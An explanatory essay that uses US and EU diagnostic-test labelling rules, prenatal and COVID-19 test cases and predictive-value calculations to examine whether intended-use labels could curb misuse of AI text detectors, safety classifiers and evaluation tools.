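# Intended-use labels for AI detectors, safety classifiers and evaluation tools: what diagnostic test regulation shows

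## Diagnostic labels, AI safety tools and what counts as misuse

An in vitro diagnostic (IVD) is a test on a sample from the human body, such as blood or urine, to detect disease or monitor a person's health. In the United States and the European Union, makers of IVDs must state in writing what each test is for, how well it performs and when it may give a wrong result. A test's intended use ("intended purpose" in EU law) is the statement of what it measures, in whom, who uses it and for which decision. Laboratories and clinicians can still use the test in other ways, which is called off-label use. Companies that offer AI tools for detecting machine-written text, blocking harmful content or evaluating other AI models often publish similar statements. Diagnostic testing has had legal duties to publish such statements for decades, but it is unsettled whether a legal duty would reduce misuse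 of AI tools.

Prenatal screening is a clear example of the problem. The test analyses fragments of fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood and estimates the risk that the fetus has certain genetic abnormalities. To find out whether the fetus has one, a doctor must sample the placenta or the amniotic fluid, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022) that some patients had ended pregnancies based on the screening result alone. For DiGeorge syndrome, a rare condition in which a small piece of chromosome 22 is missing, follow-up testing failed to confirm about seven in ten positive screens. Three lawyers, Mullen, Gibbs and Javitt, make the same distinction between screening and diagnosis in *FDA Issues Safety Warning Regarding Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing* (2022).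 The FDA had not reviewed any of these tests, so this case shows the misuse but not how well an approved label would prevent it.

A detector score can be given the same weight. In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University reported a first-year student for using AI to write an essay. The professor cited a score of 100% from the AI detector of Turnitin, which also sells plagiarism-checking software, and the student's remark that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but had not had AI write the essay. The university found the student responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, a New York judge annulled the finding (Marber, 2026). Her reasons were mostly procedural. The professor had later encouraged the student to contest the finding, the university had ignored two other detectors that rated the essay as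 human work, and the official who issued the finding also decided the appeal. She did not decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is accurate.

In its user guide, *Using the AI Writing Report*, Turnitin warns instructors not to make a score "the sole basis for adverse actions" and asks for further scrutiny and human judgment. Whether Adelphi went against that advice is debatable, since the professor had also met the student and asked about the essay. The FDA's advice on prenatal screening is much harder to satisfy by accident, because a named procedure has to follow a positive result. Nobody can take a second sample from an essay. An instructor can look at drafts or question the student, but neither is a confirmatory test in the medical sense, which limits the comparison between the two fields.

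### The package insert and the four parties

FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostics* describes IVDs ranging from home-use kits to genetic tests that help doctors choose a treatment. The product comes with a package insert, in which the maker states the test's intended use, procedure, limitations and performance. One rule in FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Device Labeling Requirements* is directly relevant to the prenatal case. If a certain result always calls for a more specific or more sensitive test, the maker must say so.

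"Labelling" covers more than the package insert. *Labeling for In Vitro Diagnostic Products (IVDs), Including Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs)*, by FDA official Lowe (2024), lists test menus and report templates among the documents that may carry the required information. Lowe says labelling is meant to inform users, health care professionals and patients about a test's use, limitations and performance. A test without truthful labelling is legally "misbranded", which gives the regulator grounds to act.

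Four parties have a stake in what the insert contains. The maker designs the test and writes the labelling. The user is the laboratory that runs the test or the clinician who acts on the result, and these are often different people with different information. The regulator sets the labelling rules and, for some tests, reviews the text before sale. The fourth party is the person the result is about, here the patient, who usually chooses neither the test nor the threshold. Sometimes one organisation is two of these parties. For example, the prenatal screens were laboratory-developed tests, which means the same laboratory designed and ran them.

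The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, names three close counterparts for AI tools. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A "market surveillance authority" is the national regulator. In a case like Adelphi's, Turnitin would be the provider and the university the deployer. The student's parents, who ran the two other detectors on the essay, would not count as deployers.

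The list has no separate entry for the person the output is about. It defines instructions for use as information for the deployer, whereas Lowe's account of diagnostic labelling includes patients among the label's readers. Turnitin gives students guidance on what the results mean and where they fall short, but students can open the report only if the instructor makes it available.

### True results, false results and thresholds

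To measure how often a test errs, researchers compare its results with those of a reference standard, a method they accept as settling whether the condition is present. The older term was "gold standard", and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* attributes the change of name to doubts about how authoritative some of these methods are.

The comparison yields four counts. *Biostatistics*, an article on reading tables of such counts, uses an example from earlier work by Remein and Wilkerson, who gave a blood glucose test to 70 people with diabetes and 510 presumably healthy people.

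| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 56 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) |
| Negative result | 14 (false negatives) | 461 (true negatives) |
| Total | 70 | 510 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 56 of 70, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 461 of 510, or about 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, 49 of 510, or just under 10%. Prevalence is the share of true cases among everyone tested, 70 of 580, or 12%.

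That last figure applies only to the study, because the researchers chose how many people with diabetes to include. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* cautions that such prevalence is artificial and may differ from the prevalence among a clinic's patients. This matters because the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, changes with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains.

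Many tests produce a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold for a positive result. That choice trades sensitivity against specificity. If a high number points to the condition, a lower threshold catches more true cases but also flags more healthy people.

*From blue November to broader diagnosis* applies the same four counts beyond blood samples, to any symptom, signal or image from which a doctor infers a condition. They work equally well for an essay or a chat message, but AI tools often lack a reference standard. A company can measure its detector on texts whose origin it knows, whereas an instructor with a disputed essay does not know its origin.

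### Three kinds of AI tool

An AI detector estimates whether AI made a piece of text, an image or a recording. Turnitin's detector analyzes prose in seven languages and reports the percentage of the qualifying text it classes as likely AI-generated. The score usually informs the decision whether to question a student or open a misconduct case. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* presents questioning the student as the tool's main purpose, with the score as a starting point for conversation.

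The percentage is easy to misread. A score of 100% means the model flagged all the qualifying text, not that there is a 100% probability that the student cheated. The Adelphi student wrote in an objection that the two other detectors found "a 0% chance" of AI writing. If that description was right, the case file contained a share of text and a probability, which are not on the same scale.

A safety classifier sorts prompts, outputs or posts into allowed and harmful categories. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 4. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and assesses a prompt's text and images together. It labels content safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the content categories violated. Applications use this label to decide whether to let a message through, commonly without human review.

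The chipmaker NVIDIA also offers Llama Guard 4 through its service. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists the intended users as developers and organisations that want to add safety classification to applications built on language models. NVIDIA adds that it did not develop the model and refers readers to Meta's model card, a developer's description of what a model is for and how it performs. A deployer who gets the classifier from NVIDIA is therefore one step removed from Meta's account of it, like a clinician who sees a laboratory's report but not the test's package insert.

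Evaluation tools measure an AI model's abilities or behaviour. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others are procedures for human assessors, such as the framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which assessors use to grade an AI system from "lagging" to "industry leading" on a series of criteria. The results help people decide whether to release, buy or deploy a model. The four counts are harder to apply to these tools, because a score or grade has no false positives until somebody sets a pass mark and says what passing is supposed to guarantee.

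### Four kinds of misuse

*The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems for bias during design, says that an accurate model can become unsafe when used out of context. Its examples include using a model on a population it was not built for and relying on it for decisions it was not designed to support. These are separate faults, and diagnostic testing suggests two more.

Using a tool on the wrong population means applying it to people or material outside the group its maker has evidence for. A laboratory does this if it compares children's results with a normal range that the maker established in adults. For a detector, the population is texts and the people who write them. Turnitin, for example, warns that its model does not reliably detect AI-generated poetry, scripts or code.

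The prenatal screens were used for the wrong purpose. The sample and the patient were suitable, and the laboratory may have done everything correctly, but somebody treated an initial screening result as a final diagnosis. Concluding that someone cheated from a detector score alone is the same mistake.

A user who follows the wrong procedure or applies the wrong threshold is running the tool or reading its output incorrectly. Turnitin found more false positives among scores below 20%, and its reports now show an asterisk instead of a score from 1% to 19%. Reports from before July 8, 2024 may still show the number. An instructor who acts on a 12% score in one of those older reports is using a threshold that Turnitin has abandoned.

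When a maker's claims exceed the evidence, the misconduct is the maker's. Many laboratories advertised prenatal screens as "highly accurate" and as offering "peace of mind". The studies that the FDA reviewed gave some support to this for Down syndrome, where diagnostic testing confirmed about nine in ten positive results. For disorders in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing, it confirmed about 2% to 30% of positive results, depending on the condition. A customer who read only the advertisement could not have known about this difference.

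A labelling duty addresses exaggerated claims most directly, because it binds the party that makes them. The maker has to publish performance figures, and anyone can compare the advertising with them. But a regulator must still be willing to enforce the duty. The FDA had a general policy of not enforcing its requirements on most laboratory-developed tests, and in 2022 it could do little more than encourage the prenatal testing laboratories to provide clear and complete information.

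When the risk is a wrong population or a wrong procedure, the label supplies a fact the user may not have, and a user who wants a correct answer has good reason to follow it. Software makers can also build such conditions into the product. Turnitin's detector produces no report for a file with fewer than 300 words of prose or in an unsupported language, so an instructor cannot ignore those two limits. Makers have less control over the purpose for which a score is used. When an academic panel decides what a score proves, compliance with the label depends on the panel, the university's rules and occasionally a judge. The EU's AI Act still gives makers some reason to anticipate use outside the intended purpose, since it uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for such use when it may result from predictable human behaviour.

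*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* ranks the available measures in a similar order. In its scheme, warnings and disclaimers about risky uses reach only the "basic" level. Practical controls, such as restricting access and monitoring for common misuses, reach a higher level, and the top level requires checks or penalties. These grades reflect a judgment about good practice, not a measurement of how much misuse each step prevents.

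### Two answers

People who expect labels to work argue that they inform users and establish who is responsible. Mount Royal University in Canada, for example, used a maker's warning to support its argument in its *Advisory* on AI detection. The university decides misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the charge must be more likely true than not, and it argues that a detector score cannot meet that standard. Its first reason is that Turnitin itself disclaims use of the score to punish students.

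Sceptics reply that labels go unread and mainly shift blame. Futurism's *Witch Hunt*, drawing on reporting by Australia's public broadcaster, describes how Australian Catholic University used Turnitin's detector and then required accused students to hand over their notes and entire internet search histories to prove their innocence. It is unclear whether the staff involved had read Turnitin's warning, so the case fits the sceptical view but doesn't establish it. Turnitin's own guidance gives firmer support to the worry about blame, because it leaves the final decision on misconduct to the instructor. On the hopeful view, the instructor should be responsible, because they know the student and the course. A sceptic would answer that the guidance lets the company sell a score that invites accusations, while the instructor is held responsible for mistakes and the student suffers the consequences.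 The disagreement depends largely on whether people who have seen a limitation act differently, and whether anything happens to those who see it and carry on.

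## What the law requires diagnostic test makers to declare

In the United States, an FDA rule, 21 CFR 809.10(b), lists fifteen items for a diagnostic test's package insert. The maker must present those that apply in one place and in a fixed order, so a laboratory worker who knows one insert can find the limitations in another fairly quickly.

As an example, the table compares the fifteen items with the contents of Hologic's *Rapid fFN Cassette Kit* (2020), the insert for a test that assesses the risk of premature birth. The test detects fetal fibronectin, a protein at the boundary between the fetal membranes and the womb. Early delivery is more likely when this protein appears in vaginal secretions between 24 and 34 weeks of pregnancy.

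| Item | What the maker must state | What the Rapid fFN insert contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product name | Rapid fFN Cassette Kit |
| 2 | Intended use and type of procedure | Aid to assessing the risk of preterm delivery in two groups of women |
| 3 | Summary of the test, with its merits and limitations | The problem of predicting preterm birth and the role of the protein |
| 4 | Scientific principles | Antibodies capture the protein and form a line on a strip |
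| 5 | Reagents, warnings and storage | Room-temperature storage, 18-month shelf life |
| 6 | Instruments | Reference to the analyser's own manual |
| 7 | Specimen collection and preparation | Only the maker's own collection kit is acceptable |
| 8 | Step-by-step procedure | 200 microlitres of sample, 20 minutes' reaction time |
| 9 | Results | Positive, negative or invalid |
| 10 | Limitations of the procedure | Effects of intercourse, examinations, infections and other factors |
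| 11 | Expected values | A cutoff of 0.050 micrograms per millilitre |
| 12 | Specific performance characteristics | Agreement with an older version of the test |
| 13 | Bibliography | Numbered references |
| 14 | Name and place of business of the maker, packer or distributor | Hologic |
| 15 | Date of last revision | November 2020 |

### Intended use and limitations

The regulation does not prescribe wording for the intended use. In FDA's *Labeling Requirements for In Vitro Diagnostic Products (IVD), Including LDTs* (2024), the transcript of a webinar for laboratories, Lowe explains that intended-use statements generally name the substance the test measures, the purpose, the disease or condition, the method, the specimen, the kind of result, the patients and the setting.

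The Rapid fFN insert puts most of this in one long sentence. The test helps to assess the risk of delivery within 7 or 14 days in women who are between 24 weeks and 34 weeks and 6 days pregnant, with symptoms of early labour, intact membranes and a cervix open less than 3 centimetres. A second sentence adds women without symptoms who are carrying one baby and have a routine visit between 22 weeks and 30 weeks and 6 days. For them, the test addresses the risk of delivery by 34 weeks and 6 days. The section ends with the maker's praise for the product as "a significant and critically needed improvement" in managing preterm labour, which does not limit the test's use, although readers look to this part of the label for such limits.

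Item 10 requires the maker to state the limitations of the procedure and any known outside factors or interfering substances that affect results. This covers only known interference, and a maker cannot disclose interference it has never looked for. The insert goes further than the rule and lists substances whose interference the maker has not ruled out, including blood cells, bacteria and semen. It also warns that the result is not absolute evidence for or against an early delivery, and that clinicians should always combine it with an examination and other risk factors.

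Two of the limitations concern procedure. Staff must not read the strip by eye, and the maker has not established that the test is safe and effective with any other cutoff. The analyser makes both limitations easier to follow because it applies the cutoff itself and displays only a category. Turnitin also builds a limit into its product, by refusing to score short files.

### Where "contraindication" applies

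The insert also has a section headed "Contraindications", a word that does not appear in 809.10(b). The diagnostic rule requires limitations, warnings, precautions and other "limiting statements". A contraindication is a stated situation in which nobody should use the product, while a limitation is a condition under which the test may give a wrong or uninterpretable result.

The term "contraindication" comes from the wider law on medical devices. The general rule for prescription devices, 21 CFR 801.109, lists relevant contraindications among the information practitioners must receive. FDA approval documents also have a heading for them. Innolitics' *PartoSure test* (2018), a copy of the agency's summary for a different preterm delivery test, has the entry "There are no known contraindications" and refers readers to the labelling for warnings and precautions. A test with no listed contraindications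 can therefore still have limitations.

Rapid fFN is contraindicated in several situations, for different reasons. If the cervix has opened to 3 centimetres or more, or the membranes have ruptured, delivery is usually imminent and the test adds little. If a woman has moderate or heavy bleeding, doctors should look for its source first. If a woman has a cervical stitch, the clinician cannot interpret the result because the maker does not have enough information about what it means.

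For women without symptoms, the list also includes sexual intercourse in the preceding 24 hours. Yet the limitations section states that a negative result is valid even after recent intercourse, and does not distinguish between women with and without symptoms. These statements are medically compatible because semen can cause a false positive, but a clinician has to read both to decide whether to take the sample. Hologic's *Sex last night?* (2024), a promotional flyer, opens with the more permissive message. It tells clinicians that a negative result is valid and that they should confirm a positive one after 24 hours, again without distinguishing between the two groups. The flyer cites a 2017 insert, so its source wording may differ from the 2020 text. Even so, it shows how a condition can become less strict between the insert and the material a busy clinician is more likely to see.

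### Expected values and performance

Item 11 covers expected values. The maker must state the range of values found in studies of various populations, explain how it established the range and identify the populations. Lowe explains that for a test that reports a number, the range is usually one measured in healthy people, sometimes with separate ranges for men, women or children. For a positive-or-negative test, the section may describe the cutoff instead.

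The Rapid fFN cutoff came from a study at several hospitals that compared sensitivity and specificity at a range of cutoffs in 117 women with symptoms and intact membranes. Later studies supported the same value for women without symptoms. The equivalent for an AI detector would be the range of scores it gives to essays known to be written by people, broken down by kind of writer, with a description of those writers.

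Item 12 requires the maker to declare performance characteristics such as accuracy, precision, specificity and sensitivity, "as appropriate". The maker must relate them to a generally accepted method, using specimens from normal and abnormal populations, and summarise the data. The rule's examples do not include positive predictive value or prevalence.

For Rapid fFN, the accepted method is an older laboratory version of the same test, and the two agreed on 94.9% of 587 samples. The new version was right every time in reproducibility studies, but those studies used control samples at about 0.015 and 0.080 micrograms per millilitre. Both concentrations are well away from the cutoff of 0.050, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the test performs on borderline samples.

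Doctors cannot learn from either figure how many women with a positive result will deliver soon. Hologic gives that information in a separate brochure for health care providers, *Rapid fFN for the TLiIQ System* (2020). In a study of 763 women with symptoms, 22 delivered within seven days. The older version of the test flagged 19 of them, a sensitivity of 86.4%, but also flagged 131 women who did not deliver in that time. The positive predictive value was therefore 19 out of 150, or 12.7%. Among women with a negative result, 99.5% did not deliver within seven days.

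The test is much better at ruling out an imminent delivery than at predicting one. A laboratory worker could read the insert's whole performance section without learning this, even though the maker published the figures elsewhere. A maker required to disclose "accuracy" can thus report a correct number without answering the user's question. AI toolmakers would face the same choice between reporting how often their tool agrees with an earlier model and reporting how often a flag is right.

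### How the FDA establishes intended use

A test's intended use can be broader than the statement its maker prints. The US regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent includes labelling claims, advertising such as flyers, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

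FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explains that during premarket review the FDA typically judges intended use from the maker's submission, especially the draft labelling, but can consider much more evidence once the product is on sale. According to *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software*, an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, even a product labelled for research use only may need FDA clearance or approval if its marketing suggests a clinical use.

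The definition also protects makers. Since an amendment in 2021, the FDA does not treat a firm as intending an unapproved use of an authorised or exempt device solely because the firm knows that health care providers use it that way. This is reasonable because makers do not control medical decisions. However, it also lets a maker claim a narrow use, which generally requires less evidence than a broad one, and keep selling to customers it knows will exceed that claim, as long as nothing else shows that it intends the broader use. An AI company under the same rule could not advertise its detector as a way to catch cheats while stating in the user guide that it is not meant for punishing students, but it could still sell to a university that it knew was relying on scores alone.

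### Premarket review and misbranding

In premarket review, the FDA compares the label with the maker's data. For the highest-risk tests, the agency decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the test is safe and effective, including whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. Many moderate-risk tests take an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its test is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Other tests are exempt from review. According to the FDA webinar, the labelling duties are the same in every case, but the maker of an exempt test only has to keep its labelling on file and show it to inspectors if they ask.

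Rapid fFN is in the highest-risk class, so the FDA also reviews changes to its labelling. beudamed's *P920048 S024* (2023), a copy of an FDA record, shows that the agency received one such change on July 31, 2023 and approved it on August 24. The current insert may therefore differ from the 2020 version. The FDA's website has the labelling for tests with full approval but not for tests cleared through 510(k), so outsiders who want to compare a cleared test's advertising with its label have to get the label elsewhere.

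A diagnostic test is misbranded if its labelling, which can include promotional material, is false or misleading or does not display the required information prominently. It can also be misbranded if it lacks adequate directions for use. eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines these as directions that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes, and omitting a purpose can make them inadequate. Prescription devices follow a separate rule because laypeople could not use many of them safely under any directions, but practitioners must still receive information for the purposes the maker promotes. If a maker advertises a use that the insert does not cover, the insert can therefore be inadequate even if everything in it is true.

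These requirements apply to the test and the firms that sell it. A clinician who ignores a truthful and complete insert does not make the test misbranded.

### A boxed warning for ovarian mass tests

The FDA has decided that ordinary labelling is not enough for some tests. One group of these tests measures proteins in the blood of women who are about to have surgery for a pelvic mass and combines them into a score for the likelihood of cancer. The score helps a doctor decide whether a specialist cancer surgeon should operate. The FDA feared that doctors would also use it to screen healthy women or to decide whether a woman needed surgery.

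The permitted use closely follows the evidence FDA asks for. *Ovarian Adnexal Mass Assessment Score Test System* (2011) sets out an "OR" rule: a woman should see a specialist if the doctor's own assessment, the score or both suggest cancer. A low score never cancels a referral. Adding the score in this way cannot lower sensitivity or raise specificity. Makers must show that the combination has a significantly higher negative predictive value than the doctor's assessment alone, meaning that a larger share of the women with a negative result are free of cancer. They must also show that any fall in positive predictive value is clinically acceptable. This comparison does not test how the score performs when a doctor uses it alone.

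The same guidance provides a template for a boxed precaution against using the test without an independent clinical or radiological evaluation, for screening, or to decide whether to operate. The template also lists unnecessary testing, unnecessary surgery and delayed diagnosis as possible harms. The FDA's *Ovarian Adnexal Mass Assessment Score Test System; Labeling; Black Box Restrictions* made a boxed warning compulsory in December 2011. The box must appear in advertising and promotional material as well as the labelling. The requirement was still in eCFR's *Ovarian adnexal mass assessment score test system* in June 2026.

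The FDA called the warning necessary for safe use but expected it to have little effect. In its economic analysis, the agency noted that the labelling already advised against off-label use, and predicted that the warning would reduce such use only among the small number of users whom a less visible warning would not deter. The agency was estimating the cost to the single manufacturer affected, and it cited no measurements of off-label use. Its forecast still weakens the case for citing the boxed warning as proof that strong warnings work.

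### Comprehension studies for consumer genetic tests

Regulators can also require makers to check whether readers understand the label before the product goes on sale. The FDA did this in 2017, after 23andMe applied to sell tests for genetic health risks directly to the public. Because customers have to interpret the results without a doctor, FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) requires makers to study whether users understand them and to publish information about the study.

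Study participants must resemble the expected customers, vary in age and education, and have no previous experience of the test or its maker. They first complete a short module on genetic risk. They then receive the labelling and sample reports and answer questions within a time limit. The questions cover the test's purpose, its limitations, the meaning of the results, other factors that may affect them, and what to do next. At least 90% of answers on each concept must normally be correct, although the FDA may accept a different criterion for some concepts.

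This standard is far more demanding than 809.10(b), under which an insert can contain every required statement and still confuse its readers. But half the participants in a passing study could still have misunderstood something, if a different 10% were wrong about each of the five concepts. The study also measures what people understand shortly after reading, in a setting that encourages them to pay attention. A customer who opens an alarming report months later may behave differently.

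The rule also controls what makers may claim. The labelling must state that the test does not diagnose disease and that customers should not use it to make medical decisions. The maker may not offer the test for prenatal testing, for predicting responses to medicines, or for cancer risks where a result could lead to harmful follow-up procedures or treatment. The FDA has since created separate classes for drug-response tests and for cancer predisposition tests (*Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System*), so a maker who wants to claim either purpose has to meet a different set of requirements.

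Of these requirements, the comprehension study would transfer most easily to AI detectors. A company could show instructors a sample report and ask whether a score of 100% means the student certainly cheated. Regulators could mark the answers without a reference standard for who wrote disputed essays.

### The European rules

The EU's Regulation 2017/746 has similar requirements but is more explicit about purpose. It defines a test's intended purpose as the use the maker specifies in the label, instructions, promotional material and performance evaluation. The instructions must state what the test detects or measures, in which specimen and population, and who the intended user is. They must also state the test's function, such as screening, monitoring or diagnosis, which directly addresses the confusion in the prenatal cases. The regulation also forbids makers from suggesting uses outside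 the stated purpose.

For example, QIAGEN's European *PartoSure Test Instructions for Use* (2024) has a separate section on the intended user, which is not one of the fifteen American items. The company's European *PartoSure Test Summary of Safety and Performance* (2025) limits the test to trained professionals in a clinical setting and rules out self-testing. The summary puts limitations and contraindications under one heading, although the definitions suggest a clear separation between the two.

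The stated population also differs between the two markets. The European summary covers women with symptoms from 20 weeks to 36 weeks and 6 days of pregnancy, while the Innolitics copy of the 2018 American summary gives 24 weeks to 34 weeks and 6 days. A doctor who tests a woman at 22 weeks is within the label in Europe but outside that American indication. Off-label use therefore departs from what the maker has declared in a particular market, but the result is not necessarily wrong.

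European law also requires makers to keep looking for problems after a test goes on sale. A maker must have a plan for collecting performance data, unless it can justify not having one, and one aim of the plan must be to identify possible systematic misuse. Rule 809.10 has no equivalent. This is arguably the most useful European provision for AI tools, because a detector company could study how institutions use its scores more easily than a test maker can track how hospitals use its paper inserts. However, finding misuse does not give the maker power over a hospital.

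In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the regulation to simplify it and reduce the burden on makers. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it becomes law, so the duties described here are those in the 2017 text.

### Tests that laboratories make themselves

American labelling law has a large gap for laboratory-developed tests such as the prenatal screens. The FDA long maintained that these tests were medical devices, and in May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out its general policy of not enforcing device requirements for them. The rule would have required most laboratories to comply with the labelling requirements by May 6, 2026.

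The FDA's *Labeling*, a set of answers for laboratories, describes a plan under which each test would have needed a clear intended use and a summary of the data behind its performance claims. The agency intended to look closely at claims of superior performance, because in its experience they had led competitors to make escalating claims. This scrutiny might have helped with the advertising for prenatal screens. For many tests already on sale, the agency would have asked laboratories to submit their labelling instead of requiring a full premarket review.

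In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, and the FDA withdrew it that September. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA has no statutory authority over traditional laboratory-developed tests. The states and the federal agency that administers CLIA, the law on laboratory quality, oversee these services. The FDA can still regulate test kits, sample collection kits and some software that interprets results, even when it cannot regulate the underlying test.

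Two laboratories can therefore offer patients similar tests under very different disclosure rules. The maker of a commercial kit must provide the fifteen items, but 809.10(b) does not apply to a method that a laboratory develops itself. The EU's 2017 regulation also makes concessions for hospitals that make their own tests, but only if the hospital justifies why no equivalent commercial test meets its patients' needs and publishes a declaration about the tests it makes.

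The gap matters for AI because many companies build safety classifiers and use them on their own services. A labelling duty that applies only when one firm sells a tool to another would not cover these classifiers, just as the American rule does not cover the laboratory's own test. Extending the duty to internal tools would close that gap, but the label's main readers would then be regulators and the people whose messages the classifier blocks, since the company already knows its own product.

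Section 809.10(b) sets out what the maker of a commercial kit must tell its customers. It does not require clinicians to read the insert, even a complete one, or laboratories to count the tests they run outside the intended use. Evidence of how often customers depart from the label has to come from inspection records, surveys and case reports.

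## Why a test's accuracy holds only for its stated use

Researchers measure a test's sensitivity and specificity on people whose condition they already know. Users know only the result and want to infer the condition. For a flagged item, they need the positive predictive value (the share of flagged items that are cases), and for an unflagged item, the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged items that are non-cases). Both values change with prevalence, so a maker cannot give a single figure for either that holds for every user.

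### What a positive result means

*Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the positive predictive value from Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability. Counting gives the same answer. True flags make up sensitivity × prevalence of everything tested. False flags make up the false positive rate × (1 − prevalence). The positive predictive value is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

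PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a university runs 100,000 essays through an AI detector with a sensitivity of 85%. All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Share of essays that are AI-written | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8,500 | 900 | about 90% |
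| 1% | 1% | 850 | 990 | about 46% |
| 10% | 4% | 8,500 | 3,600 | about 70% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. When AI-written essays are a tenth as common, true flags fall by 90%, while false flags rise slightly because there are more human-written essays.

This detector's likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, is 85. Multiplying the prior odds that an essay is AI-written by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. At 1% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 85 to 99, slightly worse than even. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if more than about 1.2% of the essays are AI-written, and it is right 95% of the time only if about 18% are. Mount Royal University decides misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities. If a panel using that standard had no other evidence, the same flag could be sufficient in one course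 but not in another where fewer essays are AI-written.

The FDA gave laboratories a similar warning about COVID-19 antigen tests in November 2020. RAPS (2020), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported the agency's example of a test with 98% specificity. At 10% prevalence, 20% of the test's positive results are false, and at 0.1% prevalence, 96% are false. The trade publication MedTech Dive called that 96% a "false positive rate", but the term usually means the share of uninfected people who test positive, which is 2% in both settings. Buyers of AI detectors could easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of positive results that are false.

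Prevalence can also change quickly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose from about 1% in 2022 to 56% in 2025. In 2025, the share was 39% for domestic applicants and 69% for international ones. These are shares of flagged applicants, not true prevalence, but any positive predictive value calculated in 2022 would no longer have held in 2025.

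### What a negative result means

People often use evaluation tools for reassurance, so the negative predictive value, the share of cleared models that are safe, matters more to them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 of 100 AI models have some dangerous property, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. On average the test misses 1.5 of the dangerous models and clears 90.25 of the 95 safe ones, so about 98% of the models it clears are safe.

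Because 95% of the models were safe before testing, a negative predictive value of 98% is only a small improvement, and the test still misses 30% of the dangerous models. If half the models were dangerous, only 76% of the cleared ones would be safe. A developer could truthfully advertise the 98% without mentioning the 30%, so a label that gives a negative predictive value should also give the sensitivity.

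Surveys can estimate how common a disease is, but nobody has made a comparable count of dangerous models among advanced AI models, so the 5% in this example would be a judgment. Two reviewers who disagree about that figure can reach different conclusions about release from the same clean result.

### Why sensitivity and specificity change too

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, though it acknowledges exceptions. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that check citations, makes the same assumption when it compares tools. At a realistic rate of 2% bad citations, about 24 of every 25 flags from the language model GPT-5.1 were false alarms, but *HALLMARK* argues that its ranking of tools holds at any prevalence because the ranking depends only on detection rates and false positive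 rates. This is correct if those rates stay the same in the new setting.

The accuracy of a COVID-19 antigen test changed when two Wisconsin universities used it beyond its authorised use. The FDA had authorised the test for people within five days of their first symptoms, but the universities also used it on people without symptoms. *Performance of an Antigen-Based Test for Asymptomatic and Symptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Testing* (Pray, Ford and colleagues, 2021) compared the test's results with those of PCR, a laboratory method that detects the virus's genetic material.

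| | With symptoms | Without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| People infected, by PCR | 40 of 227 (17.6%) | 17 of 871 (2.0%) |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 41.2% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 94.1% | 33.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.9% | 98.8% |

Lower prevalence explains only part of the fall in positive predictive value. If the test had kept the sensitivity and specificity in the first column, its positive predictive value for people without symptoms would have been about 60%. The rest of the drop, to 33%, came from the test making more errors. This estimate is rough, because only 17 people without symptoms were infected and half of the study's false positives occurred within one hour at one site. But the University of Arizona found a similar fall in sensitivity with the same test, from 80% to 32%.

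A test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the kinds of cases and non-cases tested, which is called the spectrum effect. In Wisconsin, samples from infections that the antigen test missed generally contained less viral material. Non-cases vary as well. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, a positive result would mean a 65% chance of disease in the first group and a 30% chance in the second.

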